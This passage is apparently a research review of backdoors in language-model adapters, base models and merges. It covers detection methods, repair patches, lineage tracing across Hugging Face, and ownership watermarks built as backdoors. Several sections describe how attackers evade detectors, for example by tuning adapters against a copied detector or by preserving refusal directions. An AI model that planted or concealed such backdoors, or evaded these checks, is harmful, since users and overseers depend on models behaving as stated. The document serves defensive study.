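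An attacker can also try to evade the detector. Sun and colleagues simulated one who trains a copy of PEFTGuard on the same data, then makes small changes to a malicious adapter until the copy accepts it. They conclude that the attacker loses too much performance this way, but some of their results weaken that conclusion. In one test, every altered adapter escaped detection and ordinary accuracy stayed at 97%. Average attack success fell from 99.9% to 45.5%, but the standard deviation was 48 points, which suggests that some adapters lost the backdoor while others kept nearly all of it. An attacker could test which adapters still worked before publishing them.

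### Trying inputs that resemble the trigger

A tester can also load the adapter and look for odd behaviour. The tester may not need the exact trigger, because Lelle found that backdoored adapters often respond to similar phrases too. The trigger in the main experiment cited one document from a numbered series of technical standards. In a strongly backdoored adapter, citations of other documents in the series worked 96% of the time. Citations with the same structure but to other organisations' standards worked 17% of the time, and random rare phrases worked 3% of the time. The adapter had learned to respond to the name of the series, which Lelle calls token-level generalization.

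Lelle's behavioural test places each of $m$ phrases before prompts that the adapter should flag, and records the share $r_p$ that it wrongly labels harmless. It then computes two scores:

$$\text{mean rate} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_p r_p \qquad \text{outlier gap} = \max_p r_p - \frac{1}{m}\sum_p r_p$$

If one phrase out of 20 works 60% of the time and the rest never work, the mean rate is 3%, but the gap between the highest rate and the mean is 57 points. A backdoor that responds to many of the phrases raises the mean rate instead.

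On the small Qwen model, either score separated all 30 backdoored adapters from the four clean ones, even when the phrases did not include the exact trigger. When Lelle removed every citation from the series, the outlier gap flagged 25 of the 30 and the mean rate flagged 26, again with no false alarms. The adapters they missed had weak backdoors.

The outlier-gap threshold from the small Qwen model also correctly classified all seven adapters on the larger Qwen model and all four on Llama. These results are better than the weight-based test's, but each group contained only one clean adapter, so the false-alarm rate is almost unknown.

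The success on Llama may also be partly due to luck. The Llama adapters had learned to respond to the trigger's first word, which is very common, instead of the name of the series. In the two strongest adapters, phrases beginning with that word activated the backdoor 84% to 90% of the time, compared with 6% to 10% for other phrases. Many of Lelle's test phrases happened to begin with that word. When Lelle trained adapters with a different trigger made of ordinary words, the backdoor did not respond to any other category of phrase, and the outlier gap failed.

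The tester also needs to know what misbehaviour to count. A classifier with two labels can give only one wrong answer, but a compromised chatbot might insult the user, promote a brand or refuse to help.

### Testing with an invented trigger

*Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) describes Chorus, a system that avoids guessing the trigger, but only for backdoors that make a model refuse requests. Chorus is designed for organisations that train a model together without sharing their data. In each round, every participant trains an adapter, sends it to its neighbours in a network, and averages its own with those it receives. One malicious participant can spread a backdoor this way. In a network of 16 participants, average attack success among the attacker's neighbours reached 48% to 63%, although none of them had trained on a poisoned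 example.

Chorus applies two tests to each adapter a participant receives:

1. Show the adapter a few example conversations, one of which pairs an invented trigger word with a refusal. Then ask a harmless question containing the same word. A backdoored adapter copies the refusal much more readily than a clean one. All the recipients of the adapter run this test and vote.
2. Collect phrases that the adapter tends to produce and check whether it has memorised one of them. Showing a model a phrase normally makes the model more likely to repeat it, but has little effect if the model has already memorised it.

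For the second test, let $\Delta(\theta, y)$ be the average gain in the log probability per token of phrase $y$ after model $\theta$ has seen it in an example. The recipient compares the sender's adapter with its own:

$$r(y) = \frac{\Delta(\theta_{\text{sender}}, y)}{\Delta(\theta_{\text{recipient}}, y)}$$

The recipient rejects the adapter if the ratio is below 0.1 for any phrase. Across runs with one to three attackers, the ratio was at most 0.024 for attackers' adapters and at least 0.110 for benign ones. Phrases that every chatbot has memorised would distort the comparison, so the recipient first discards those that barely affect its own adapter.

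In the main tests, with two base models and two datasets, Chorus caught every malicious adapter in every round. Average attack success among the attacker's neighbours was at most 2.2%, and Chorus wrongly rejected 0.1% to 4.7% of honest adapters. A competing method, which looks for adapters that differ from their neighbours, rejected more than a third of the honest ones. Chorus made training take three to four times as long.

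These results depend on an honest majority among each participant's neighbours. Someone who downloads a single adapter from a hub has no neighbours to vote with, and may not have a trusted adapter for the comparison. The first test could still help them, though on its own it missed about 10% of the attacker's adapters even with voting.

### What a 1% false-alarm rate means for a hub

Malicious adapters are probably rare, so even an accurate detector would mostly flag innocent ones. Suppose a hub has 100,000 adapters, of which 10 are malicious, and a detector finds all 10 but also flags 1% of the clean ones. The number of false alarms is

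$$0.01 \times 99{,}990 \approx 1{,}000$$

and the share of flagged adapters that are malicious is

$$\frac{10}{10 + 1{,}000} \approx 1\%$$

A second test with the same error rates would leave about 10 false alarms and the 10 malicious adapters, if its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first. The number of false alarms may be higher, since both tests could flag a harmless adapter with an unusual training history.

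The hub would need a test with a false-alarm rate of 0.01% to get only 10 false alarms. Showing with 95% confidence that a test meets this rate would require running it on about 30,000 clean adapters without a false alarm. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues tested 50 per base model.

False alarms matter less to a user, who can choose another adapter, than to a hub. A hub that removed 1,000 harmless uploads to stop 10 malicious ones would anger many developers, so it would do better to use the detector to decide which adapters to examine more closely.

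### Repairing an adapter instead of judging it

Another option is to weaken any backdoor without first checking whether there is one. Huo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) do this in *LoRA-Patch* for backdoors that make a model answer harmful requests. They assume the user trusts the base model, and compare how it represents harmful requests with and without the adapter.

Researchers compute a refusal direction for each layer by averaging the model's internal state over a set of harmful prompts and subtracting the average over harmless ones. This direction tends to separate requests the model refuses from those it answers. In one comparison on Llama 3.1, a clean adapter changed this direction moderately and five backdoored adapters changed it much more.

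Let $b$ be the base model's refusal direction and $c$ the direction with the adapter loaded, both scaled to length 1. The patch finds the part of $c$ at right angles to $b$, and adds both directions to the internal state $h$ while the model runs:

$$o = c - (c \cdot b)\,b \qquad h' = h + \alpha_b\, b + \alpha_o \frac{o}{\|o\|}$$

The first addition pushes the model towards the trusted base model's representation of refusal. The second adjusts that push to fit how the adapted model represents refusal. The constants $\alpha_b$ and $\alpha_o$ set the strength. The patch applies only to the last eight layers and leaves the base model and the adapter file unchanged.

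The table gives averages over five backdoor attacks, before and after the patch, for adapters trained on mathematics and on commonsense questions.

| Base model | Attack success, mathematics | Accuracy, mathematics | Attack success, commonsense | Accuracy, commonsense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 76.8% → 39.0% | 72.3% → 70.3% | 73.5% → 42.0% | 82.4% → 82.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.7% → 40.2% | 70.6% → 69.2% | 75.4% → 60.4% | 79.7% → 80.2% |
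| Mistral 7B | 78.2% → 50.1% | 59.7% → 57.4% | 78.6% → 71.1% | 80.2% → 79.9% |

The patch takes about 15 seconds to compute for Llama 3 and reduces accuracy only slightly, but many attacks still succeed. It did better than further fine-tuning, pruning and CROW, which left average attack success at 72% to 80% on the mathematics adapters. Average attack success on Llama 3 fell much further, to 23%, when Huo and colleagues used general instructions instead of mathematics problems as the harmless prompts.

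Part of the improvement may come from general caution, because the patch pushes the model towards refusal whether or not the trigger is present. Scores on mathematics and commonsense questions would not show whether the model had started refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous. I see no obvious reason why the patch would stop a backdoor that promotes a brand, and it could worsen one that makes the model refuse requests.

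An attacker who knows about the patch can train the adapter to preserve the base model's refusal directions. In a test on Llama 3, the patch's average relative cut in attack success fell from 56% to about 22% when the adapter was trained this way.

Users with some clean data can also try fine-mixing, which blends the compromised weights with the original pretrained ones and then trains the result on clean examples. In tests by Sun and colleagues, it cut the success rate of one film-review backdoor from 100% to 7.2%, close to the 4.6% for a model without a backdoor, and lowered accuracy by less than a point. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data cut the rate to 9.8%, so this backdoor may have been easy to remove.

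Checking or repairing adapters one at a time cannot rule out harm that appears only when a user combines them. LoRA-Patch might help because a user could compute the patch with all the chosen adapters loaded, but Huo and colleagues tested it only on single adapters.

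## How far can a compromised base model spread, and can its descendants be found?

A backdoor in a popular base model could end up in thousands of derivatives, whose developers may not know that anything is wrong. When someone discovers the backdoor, the model hub has to find the derivatives before it can warn their users.

### How large model families are

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) mapped the family trees of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, using the parents that developers declare. Many trees are wide and shallow, although a few are nearly 40 generations deep. The data contain 191,072 links from a parent to a fine-tuned child, but only 40,922 chains of two such links and 10,965 of three. The first two counts imply an average of about 0.2 fine-tuned children per fine-tuned model.

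A few derivatives have far more offspring than this average. IBM's Granite 3.1 model had 146 descendants, of which 18 were direct children. The other 128 all descended from two of those children.

In *A First Look at Model Supply Chain*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 1.82 million models from June 2025. They also counted adapters, merges and quantized copies, which store the weights with less precision. Of the 25,184 families they found, four-fifths had five or fewer models, but 117 had more than 1,000. The largest, descended from the small language model Qwen1.5-0.5B, had 32,554. The ten largest families contained about 174,000 models, or roughly 10% of the hub.

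In *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications*, Ma, Quan and colleagues (2025) report a much higher concentration, with 98,436 of the 109,211 models in their dataset (90%) coming from 161 base models. However, they started from models used in 3,859 applications and followed fine-tuning links outward, which mostly adds members of large families. Across the whole hub, Chen and colleagues found that 69% of models declared no relation to any other, though the remaining 31% accounted for 88% of downloads.

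These counts are more than a year old. Between March and July 2025, users added about 27,300 models a week and deleted about 6,200. At that pace, the hub would have had about 3.3 million models by late October 2026, close to the 3.19 million that Hugging Face listed. The same extrapolation gives about 940,000 declared derivatives, up from the 541,000 counted.

Models that others build on accounted for 82% of downloads in 2025, so a compromised base model would probably do most of its harm directly while it stayed online. Its derivatives matter more once somebody discovers the backdoor. If the hub removes the base model, adapters that load it from there stop working, but full fine-tunes, merges and quantized copies remain available because they contain their own weights.

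An attacker could also target a popular derivative. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) describes a growing layer of intermediaries who compress, fine-tune or repackage other people's models. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, a community account, lmstudio-community, had 16.4% of downloads, more than any other developer. DeepSeek had 9.6%.

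### What a count of unsafe models measures

Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, followed 16,977 models on Hugging Face that a security database had flagged as unsafe. Public code on GitHub referred to 3,757 of them (22%), across 5,040 projects. Developers had fine-tuned 136 of them into 419 derivatives, and 1,239 applications hosted on Hugging Face referred to at least one.

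The database covers three kinds of threat:

- Deserialization threats are malicious code in a model file that runs when somebody loads the file.
- Architectural backdoors are hidden changes to a model's sequence of computations that produce the attacker's output when a trigger appears.
- Runtime threats are unsafe operations that run while the model is in use.

None of these is a backdoor in the weights, which can exist in a file that contains only ordinary numbers. The study therefore measures how widely people use models with known problems, not how often derivatives inherit a backdoor through their weights.

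Malicious loading code and backdoored weights can spread differently. A developer who saves a fine-tuned model in a safer file format leaves out any malicious loading code but keeps all the weights, including any backdoor in them. One flagged sentiment classifier appeared in 449 projects and had 24 fine-tuned derivatives, only four of which had switched to the safer format.

Even for these threats, few cases seem to be inherited. Of the 3,765 flagged models that declared a parent, only a few dozen had a flagged parent, so most problems probably first appeared in the derivative. Scanners may have missed some inherited cases, since they had not checked most of the sentiment classifier's derivatives.

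The totals also need careful interpretation. Developers use the most referenced model (976 references) mainly in automated software tests. Of the 419 derivatives, 206 came from just four models.

### An invented family tree

A rough calculation can show what determines how far a backdoor in the weights spreads. Suppose a backdoored base model has 1,000 direct derivatives, in roughly the mix that Chen and colleagues counted for the hub in 2025: 79% fine-tunes and adapters, 19% quantized copies and 2% merges. Comparing their total with the number of fine-tuning links that Laufer and colleagues found suggests that a little over half of the first group were adapters.

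The survival rates in the table are assumptions loosely based on the earlier experiments, in which LoRA preserved most backdoors and full fine-tuning weakened many. Those experiments measured attack success within each model, not the share of models that keep a backdoor.

| Kind of derivative | Number | Assumed survival | Still backdoored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapters | 440 | 90% | 396 |
| Full fine-tunes | 350 | 40% | 140 |
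| Quantized copies | 180 | 95% | 171 |
| Merges | 30 | 50% | 15 |
| Total | 1,000 | 72.2% | 722 |

For the second generation, suppose that only the full fine-tunes have derivatives, two each on average, in the same mix as before. The 140 backdoored fine-tunes then have 280 derivatives, of which 72.2%, or about 202, keep the backdoor. If $N$ is the number of direct derivatives, $\bar{s}$ their average survival rate, $n_f$ the number of full fine-tunes, $s_f$ the survival rate among them and $c$ the number of derivatives each one has, the total is

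$$R = N\bar{s} + n_f\, s_f\, c\, \bar{s} = 722 + 202 = 924$$

out of 1,700 models. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Range tried | Backdoored models |
|---|---|---|
| Survival in full fine-tunes | 10% to 100% | 660 to 1,584 |
| Derivatives per full fine-tune | 1 to 4 | 823 to 1,126 |
| Survival in adapters | 70% to 100% | 812 to 980 |
| Survival in quantized copies | 50% to 100% | 820 to 936 |
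| Survival in merges | 0% to 100% | 905 to 943 |

The rate at which backdoors survive full fine-tuning matters most, partly because it determines both how many fine-tuned models keep the backdoor and how many second-generation models can inherit it. It is also the most uncertain rate, because it depends heavily on how the attacker built the backdoor.

This ranking depends on the ranges. Halving each survival rate in turn would make adapters matter most, because there are more of them. But a survival rate of 45% seems too low for adapters, which leave the base model's weights frozen. Chen and colleagues found that parameter-efficient fine-tuning mostly preserved the parent model's susceptibility to hallucination, jailbreaking and prompt injection, but they did not test backdoors.

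Merges hardly affect the total because there are so few of them. The backdoor could well survive in more than 50% of them, since merging does not dilute a backdoor in a base model that all the contributors share.

The average of two derivatives per fine-tune can also be misleading. Suppose half of the second generation descended from one popular fine-tune, such as the developer's own chat version. About 253 of those 350 models would have the backdoor if it survived in that fine-tune, and none would if it did not. A hub that discovers a compromised base model should therefore test that model's most widely reused derivatives first.

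### What developers declare

The easiest way to find descendants is to look up the parent that each developer names. Hugging Face provides a field for this, but it is optional and nobody verifies the entries. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites a finding by Horwitz and colleagues that more than 60% of models declare no parent. Some of these have no parent because their developers trained them from scratch.

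Chen and colleagues checked 378 popular text-generation models by hand. Of the 201 that declared no parent, 79 were derivatives. Developers who named a parent were right 97% of the time, but their declarations covered only 69% of the true derivatives. If the same rates applied to the whole hub, the 541,000 declared derivatives of 2025 would correspond to about 770,000 actual ones. Less popular models may be documented better or worse, so this estimate is rough.

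A model with no listed parent is not necessarily suspicious. Google's gemma-2b-it did not link to its base model, and Hugging Face had no category for models that developers had merely converted to another file format.

Links between models can also disappear when users delete a model. In an average week, users deleted 127 models that others had built on, which left 528 descendants untraceable. A hub that removes a compromised base model should keep its links to other models on record, or its descendants will be harder to find.

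### Testing ancestry from the weights

Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, test whether two models share an ancestor without relying on any declaration. Their method applies to models built from residual blocks, each of which adds a correction to the model's internal state. In the simplest case, a block computes this correction with two matrices, $W_{\text{in}}$ and $W_{\text{out}}$. The test has four steps:

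1. Multiply the two matrices in each block to get $M = W_{\text{out}} W_{\text{in}}$.
2. Subtract a component that even independently trained models tend to share, which leaves a "residual signature".
3. Match the blocks of the two models and compute the cosine similarity between each pair of signatures.
4. Average the similarities.

The shared component is a multiple of the identity matrix $I$. If $M$ has $d$ rows and $\text{tr}(M)$ is the sum of its diagonal entries, the signature and the score for models $A$ and $B$ with $n$ blocks are

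$$R = M - \frac{\text{tr}(M)}{d} I \qquad S(A,B) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\ell=1}^{n} \cos\big(R_\ell^A, R_\ell^B\big)$$

The test treats two models as related if their score is higher than any score between the reference model and a set of independently trained models. The table gives average scores for small GPT-2-style models.

| Second model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Quantized copy | 0.999 |
| Fine-tune with LoRA, merged into the weights | 0.998 |
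| Full fine-tune | 0.980 |
| Pruned copy | 0.937 |
| Distilled student | 0.002 |
| Independent model | 0.003 |

The test also worked on public models. Llama-2-7B scored 0.995 with its chat version and 0.336 with Code Llama, which had gone through extensive further training. None of seven independently trained models with the same architecture scored above 0.0004.

Multiplying the matrices makes the test hard to evade by rearranging a model. Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can reorder the units inside a block without changing its output. If the matrix $P$ describes the new order, the product stays the same:

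$$(W_{\text{out}} P^\top)(P W_{\text{in}}) = W_{\text{out}} W_{\text{in}}$$

For derivatives of four public model families, this reordering removed more than 93% of the signal from directly comparing weights but did not change the residual score.

An attacker can still train a model specifically to lower the score. In one test on small networks, lowering the score to the threshold reduced performance by 1.5%, and getting it reliably below the threshold reduced performance by 12%. These losses may differ for a large language model.

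The test only works on models with the same number of blocks and the same internal width, and it doesn't show which model is the parent and which is the child. The threshold's reliability also depends on the independent models used to set it. With seven of them, the formal guarantee allows a false match rate of up to one in eight, although the large gap between the scores suggests that the real rate is much lower.

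### Recovering the proportions of a merge

A merged model has several parents, so a hub may want to know how much each one contributed. *modelDNA* describes a tool of the same name that estimates this from a small sample of the weights. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the tool reads 100 to 300 megabytes out of about 15 gigabytes. It chooses which positions to sample based only on each matrix's role, layer and size, so it samples the same positions in models of the same shape.

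Most merging methods add up the contributors' weights in fixed proportions, at least approximately. The merged model's sample $y$ is then the same mixture of the samples $x_i$ from the candidate parents:

$$y \approx \sum_i \alpha_i x_i \qquad \text{with} \qquad \sum_i \alpha_i = 1$$

Solving this directly works badly because models with a common base are almost identical, so many different mixtures fit equally well. Since the proportions add up to 1, Bin Adil and Aamir can subtract the base model's sample $x_0$ from every term:

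$$y - x_0 \approx \sum_i \alpha_i (x_i - x_0)$$

The differences on the right are samples of the task vectors, which usually point in nearly unrelated directions. For example, if the base model has the values 1.00 and 2.00 at two sampled positions, model A might change only the first, to 1.02, and model B only the second, to 2.02. A merged model with the values 1.014 and 2.006 would then contain 70% of A's change and 30% of B's.

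The tool's estimates were close to the published proportions of merges. For Monarch-7B, a DARE merge of three models, it estimated proportions of 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291, and the true values were 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. For another merge, whose proportions varied from layer to layer, its estimates for the attention layers had a correlation of 0.999 with the published values.

Even so, the tool did not label Monarch-7B a merge. It applies that label only when several parents together reduce the unexplained difference by at least 30% compared with the best single parent, because ordinary fine-tunes can show a reduction of about 25% by chance. Monarch-7B's reduction was 22%, partly because DARE deletes changes at random. The threshold avoids labeling ordinary fine-tunes as merges, but a hub that relied on the label alone would miss some merges.

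The user also has to supply the right candidates. When Bin Adil and Aamir left out the true parent of one model, the tool assigned 44% to a grandparent. This matters less once someone has identified a compromised model, because the hub then has a specific candidate to look for.

Searching a whole hub seems feasible. Sampling a model takes about two minutes, so 3.19 million models would take 12 years on one machine but less than five days on 1,000. The hub could save time by first ruling out models of a different shape.

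False matches would be a bigger problem, as with scans for backdoored adapters. The tool made none in 107 comparisons of unrelated models, but at a rate of even 0.1%, it would wrongly link about 3,000 models to the compromised one. A true match also does not prove that the backdoor survived, so the hub would still have to test each matched model for it.

### Descendants that share no weights

Weight-based tests cannot link a teacher to a student trained from fresh weights, because none of the student's weights come from the teacher. In tests by Thakur and Khoury, students predicted the same next token as their teachers slightly more often than before distillation, but their ancestry scores were no higher than those of unrelated models. A student can therefore inherit a backdoor through the teacher's output without weight-based tests detecting that the two models are related.

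Many students start from a pretrained model instead of randomly initialized weights. If a student and its teacher both started from the same Llama model, the test would correctly show that they are related. But it would also show that the student is related to every other derivative of that model, so it would not identify the teacher.

Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, look for traces in a model's probabilities instead. Fine-tuning makes a model assign higher probability to its training examples, and the model's own derivatives tend to inherit this. The method measures how the average log probability on each training task changes between two models. If one is the parent of the other, it should rise for only one task, the one on which the child trained. With $\delta_{(1)}$ and $\delta_{(2)}$ as the largest and second-largest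 changes and $\delta_{\min}$ as the lowest, the score for a possible parent is

$$s = \delta_{(1)} - \max\big(\delta_{(2)},\, |\delta_{\min}|\big)$$

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a base model on mathematics and then fine-tunes the result on summaries. The final model's log probability is 0.5 higher than the base model's on mathematics and 0.4 higher on summaries, so the base model's score as a parent is the difference, 0.1. Compared with the mathematics model, the final model's log probability is unchanged on mathematics and 0.4 higher on summaries, so the mathematics model scores 0.4 and is the better candidate.

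Unlike residual signatures, this method can identify which of two related models is the parent. This matters because backdoors pass from a parent to its fine-tuned child but not from child to parent. Across 25 small family trees, the method picked the right parent 74% of the time when the tester had the actual training examples and 56% when the tester had similar examples. Comparing the models' outputs was right 62% and 51% of the time, respectively.

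The tests assumed that no model was missing from the tree and that the tester knew the original base model and all the training tasks. They covered only fine-tuning, so it is unclear whether the method would also link students to their teachers. A watermark could help with that, but the teacher's owner would have to add it before release.

### Signed lineage records

A developer's own record is the most direct way to link a student model to its teacher. A digital signature on a model file lets users check who published it and whether anyone has changed it since. A signed lineage record, known as an attestation, would add the developer's account of how it made the model. The record could list the parent or teacher models, the training data and the operation used, such as merging or distillation. It could also identify each file by its hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents.

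With such records, a hub could look up every model that lists a compromised model's hash, then repeat the search for each model it finds. This would find distilled students and merges that look undocumented as easily as ordinary fine-tunes, as long as their developers had filled in the records honestly.

It is difficult to check whether developers' records are honest because nobody can reproduce a training run exactly, as Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) point out in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*. A matching hash shows that a file is the one in the record, but not that the developer made it as recorded. Cesarano and Monperrus also find that SLSA and in-toto, two frameworks for attesting to how software was made, cannot represent the lineage of AI models, which can have several parents from different organisations.

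Some claims about how a model was made would be easier to check than others. A hub could check a format conversion by repeating it, since conversion usually gives the same result every time. Merging is mostly arithmetic, so a hub could repeat that too if the record included the parents, the settings and any random seed. Weight-based tests could support a claim about a fine-tune's parent, but not about its training data. The hardest omission to detect would be a teacher model used for distillation.

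A valid signature would not make a model safe, since an attacker can sign a backdoored model and an honest developer can unknowingly sign its derivative. Users would also have to check the records, but when Nguyen and colleagues analysed 1,156 code files that used flagged models, none of the recurring patterns included a check of the model's origin. Some developers had switched on an option that lets a downloaded model run its own code. Signatures would probably make little difference unless the software that loads models checked them by default.

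## Do ownership watermarks built as backdoors survive merging and distillation?

The owner of a model can plant a backdoor as a hidden signature. If somebody else's model responds to the owner's secret input with the planted answer, it is probably a copy or a derivative. Researchers call such a signature a watermark or a fingerprint, but use the words inconsistently, so "mark" covers both here. Owners of open models have few other ways to find copies, since it is hard to track how such models spread (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*). Unlike lineage tests that compare weights, a mark can also work on a model that the owner can only query.

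Merging often erases an ordinary watermark when the watermarked model makes up a small part of the merge. A watermark designed to survive merging has persisted when the watermarked model made up only 10% of the merge. Distillation is harder for a watermark to survive, and the best evidence that one can pass to a student model comes from image and speech classifiers.

### Checking a suspicious model

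*Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* (Adi, Baum and colleagues, 2018) sets out the basic scheme for image classifiers. The owner takes 100 abstract pictures, gives each a random label, and trains the model to reproduce those labels. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, marked models gave the assigned label for every picture, while an unmarked model did so for 1%, the rate expected from guessing. The mark lowered ordinary accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

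To prove ownership, the owner and a judge go through four steps:

1. Before any dispute, the owner publishes a cryptographic commitment to the secret pictures and labels. It works like a sealed envelope, because nobody else can read the contents and the owner cannot change them.
2. When a suspicious model turns up, the owner opens the commitment for the judge.
3. The judge checks that the pictures and labels match the commitment, and that the labels are not simply correct.
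4. The judge shows the pictures to the suspicious model and accepts the claim if nearly all the labels match.

Without the first step, a dishonest claimant could record a model's answers to odd inputs and present them as a secret key. The second step reveals the key, and anyone who learns it can remove the mark with further training. Adi and colleagues therefore rely on a trusted judge, or on several marks that the owner reveals one at a time. They also sketch a way to prove a match without revealing the key.

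A short calculation shows how convincing a match is. Suppose the owner has ten keys, and an unrelated model gives the right answer to each with probability 0.01. If the answers are independent, the chance that it matches all ten is

$$0.01^{10} = 10^{-20}$$

Merging may destroy some of the keys, so the owner might accept three matches out of ten. The chance of a false match is then

$$\sum_{k=3}^{10} \binom{10}{k}\, 0.01^k\, 0.99^{10-k} \approx 0.00011$$

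This is good evidence against a single suspect. But an owner who screened all 3.19 million models on Hugging Face at this standard would expect about 360 false matches. Requiring five matches would cut that number to less than 0.1.

These figures assume the keys are independent. If all ten keys have the same secret answer, a model that happens to give that answer to any unusual input will match all of them. In the worst case, ten such keys are no better than one, and the chance of a false match stays at 1%. Giving each key a random label, as the 2018 scheme does, largely avoids this problem.

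### Tying the mark to ordinary skills

A watermark of this kind should not survive distillation on ordinary inputs, for the same reason that conventional backdoors usually don't. *Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction* (Jia, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2020) gives a simple example. A classifier receives two numbers between 0 and 1 and answers "yes" if their sum is above 1. The owner marks it by making it also answer "yes" whenever the second number is −1. Somebody who copies the classifier by collecting its answers to ordinary inputs never asks about −1, so the copy learns the rule about sums but not the mark, and answers "no" at −1.

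They also found that a marked network used largely different neurons for marked images and ordinary ones. Their remedy is to make it use the same neurons for both. The training loss is

$$L = L_{\text{task}} - \kappa \sum_{l} E_l$$

where $E_l$ measures how thoroughly the network mixes marked images with ordinary images of the target class at layer $l$, and $\kappa$ sets how much this counts. A student that learns to recognise the ordinary images should then also learn much of what makes the mark work.

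Jia and colleagues copied each model by having it label its own training data and training a new network on those labels. The table shows how often the watermark worked, minus the rate for models without a watermark.

| Task | Ordinary mark, copy | Entangled mark, original | Entangled mark, copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.3% | 99.9% | 65.7% |
| Clothing | 9.0% | 87.8% | 58.1% |
| Spoken words | 3.6% | 96.5% | 41.7% |
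| Clothing, deeper network | 5.7% | 94.2% | 24.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 7.8% | 25.7% | 18.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8.3% | 67.9% | 21.6% |

On average, the entangled mark worked 38.4% of the time in the copies, compared with 5.8% for the ordinary mark. Entangling lowered accuracy by 0.8 points on average and by about 3 points in the worst case. The entangled mark was much weaker on the harder image tasks, and on CIFAR-10 it hardly worked even in the original model.

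Even with the weakest of these marks, an owner could claim a copy with 95% confidence after fewer than 100 queries. That confidence level allows one false claim in 20, so an owner would want more queries before accusing anyone. The result also fits Wang and Zhao's later suggestion that a backdoor can spread through clean images when it is mixed with the model's ordinary skill.

### Marks for language models

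*Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024) adapted the idea to models that write text. The owner trains the model to give one fixed answer to about ten secret inputs, each containing a string of random characters. Marking a 13-billion-parameter model took less than a minute.

The paper tests three versions on 11 models. Two of them can be checked using only the suspicious model's answers. One of these trains all the model's weights, and the other trains only the vectors that represent its vocabulary. After users' fine-tuning, 32% to 78% of the keys still worked in these two versions, depending on the model. When all the weights were trained on keys that looked more like a normal conversation, every key survived in 11 of 12 tests and 75% survived in the other. But some of these models also gave the secret answer to inputs that merely resembled a key. One did so for 36%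 of them, which would make the key easier for a thief to guess.

With the third version, every key survived fine-tuning in all 11 models. To run the test, the owner puts the suspicious model's vocabulary vectors into the original model, adds a private adapter, and tries the keys. Changes to the suspicious model's other weights therefore don't affect the test. The owner needs the suspicious model's weights, so this version can't be used if a thief offers the model only as an online service.

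### Which marks survive merging?

Cong, He and colleagues (2024), in *Have You Merged My Model?*, planted an instructional fingerprint in the chat version of Llama 2 and merged it with WizardMath, a mathematics model. They varied the marked model's share of the merge. The table gives the percentage of the fingerprint's eight keys that still worked at each share.

| Share from marked model | Task arithmetic | Task arithmetic with DARE | TIES | TIES with DARE |
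|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 75% |
| 20% | 0% | 0% | 87.5% | 100% |
| 30% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 40% | 37.5% | 37.5% | 100% | 100% |
| 50% | 75% | 62.5% | 100% | 100% |
| 60% | 100% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 70% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The merging method mattered as much as the share. TIES preserved the mark well, as it did conventional backdoors in two-model merges.

Cong and colleagues conclude that the fingerprint is robust because every key worked in all the merges that kept at least 70% of both models' skills. But for shares of 10% to 80%, only merges made with TIES met that standard. The standard was also sensitive to small changes in score, since each skill test had just 50 questions. With one more correct mathematics answer, a task-arithmetic merge with a 70% share would have met it, and every key worked in that merge too.

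They also tested a mark that depends on numerical precision instead of a secret input. The model prints an ownership message when it runs at full precision and behaves normally when its weights are rounded to 8 bits. In merges that kept both skills, the message appeared at most 22.5% of the time. The mark has to fit within the small differences that rounding removes, which probably explains why merging disturbs it. Under TIES with DARE, the message often survived but replaced the model's normal answers, making the merged model useless.

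Yamabe, Waseda and colleagues (2024), in *MergePrint*, designed a mark for merging. The owner doesn't know which other models a thief will use, so the method uses the base model in their place and trains the mark to work in a diluted version of the owner's model:

$$\tilde{\theta} = \theta_{\text{base}} + \alpha\,(\theta_{\text{owner}} - \theta_{\text{base}})$$

A small $\alpha$ represents a merge in which the owner's model has little influence. The method also searches for a secret input that already makes the owner's chosen answer more likely, so the weights need to change less. The search penalises inputs that also produce that answer in the base model.

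The mark remained detectable when the owner's model supplied only 10% of a two-model merge. In three-model merges that included two marked models, each mark worked at least 93% of the time, even at a 10% share. The mark also survived most equal merges of up to seven models. The exception was TIES merging, where it disappeared once the researchers added Swallow-7B, a version of Llama 2 trained extensively on Japanese. That extra training probably changed the model's weights a lot, and those changes may have outweighed the mark's when TIES set the direction of change for each weight.

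Adding the MergePrint fingerprint to WizardMath changed the model's scores on ordinary tests by 0.15 points on average, compared with 0.92 for the instructional fingerprint. After fine-tuning on a public set of instructions, the MergePrint fingerprint still worked every time, while the instructional fingerprint worked 34% of the time.

The two merging studies found different survival rates for instructional fingerprints. In an equal merge made with task arithmetic, Yamabe and colleagues found that the fingerprint worked 6% of the time, while Cong and colleagues found 75%. Yamabe and colleagues used WizardMath as the marked model and required the response to begin with the secret answer. Cong and colleagues used the Llama chat model and accepted the answer anywhere in the response. Making the responses less random hardly changed the 6%, so sampling is probably not the reason for the difference.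 Whatever the reason, 75% is not a reliable estimate for other models.

MergePrint's false-match rate is also uncertain. None of seven other models gave the secret answer, but with so few models tested, the true rate could be as high as 35% (at 95% confidence). Using several keys would help. When Yamabe and colleagues planted 20 keys in one model and merged it equally with another, 17 worked at least 96% of the time in the merged model, and the other three worked rarely or never.

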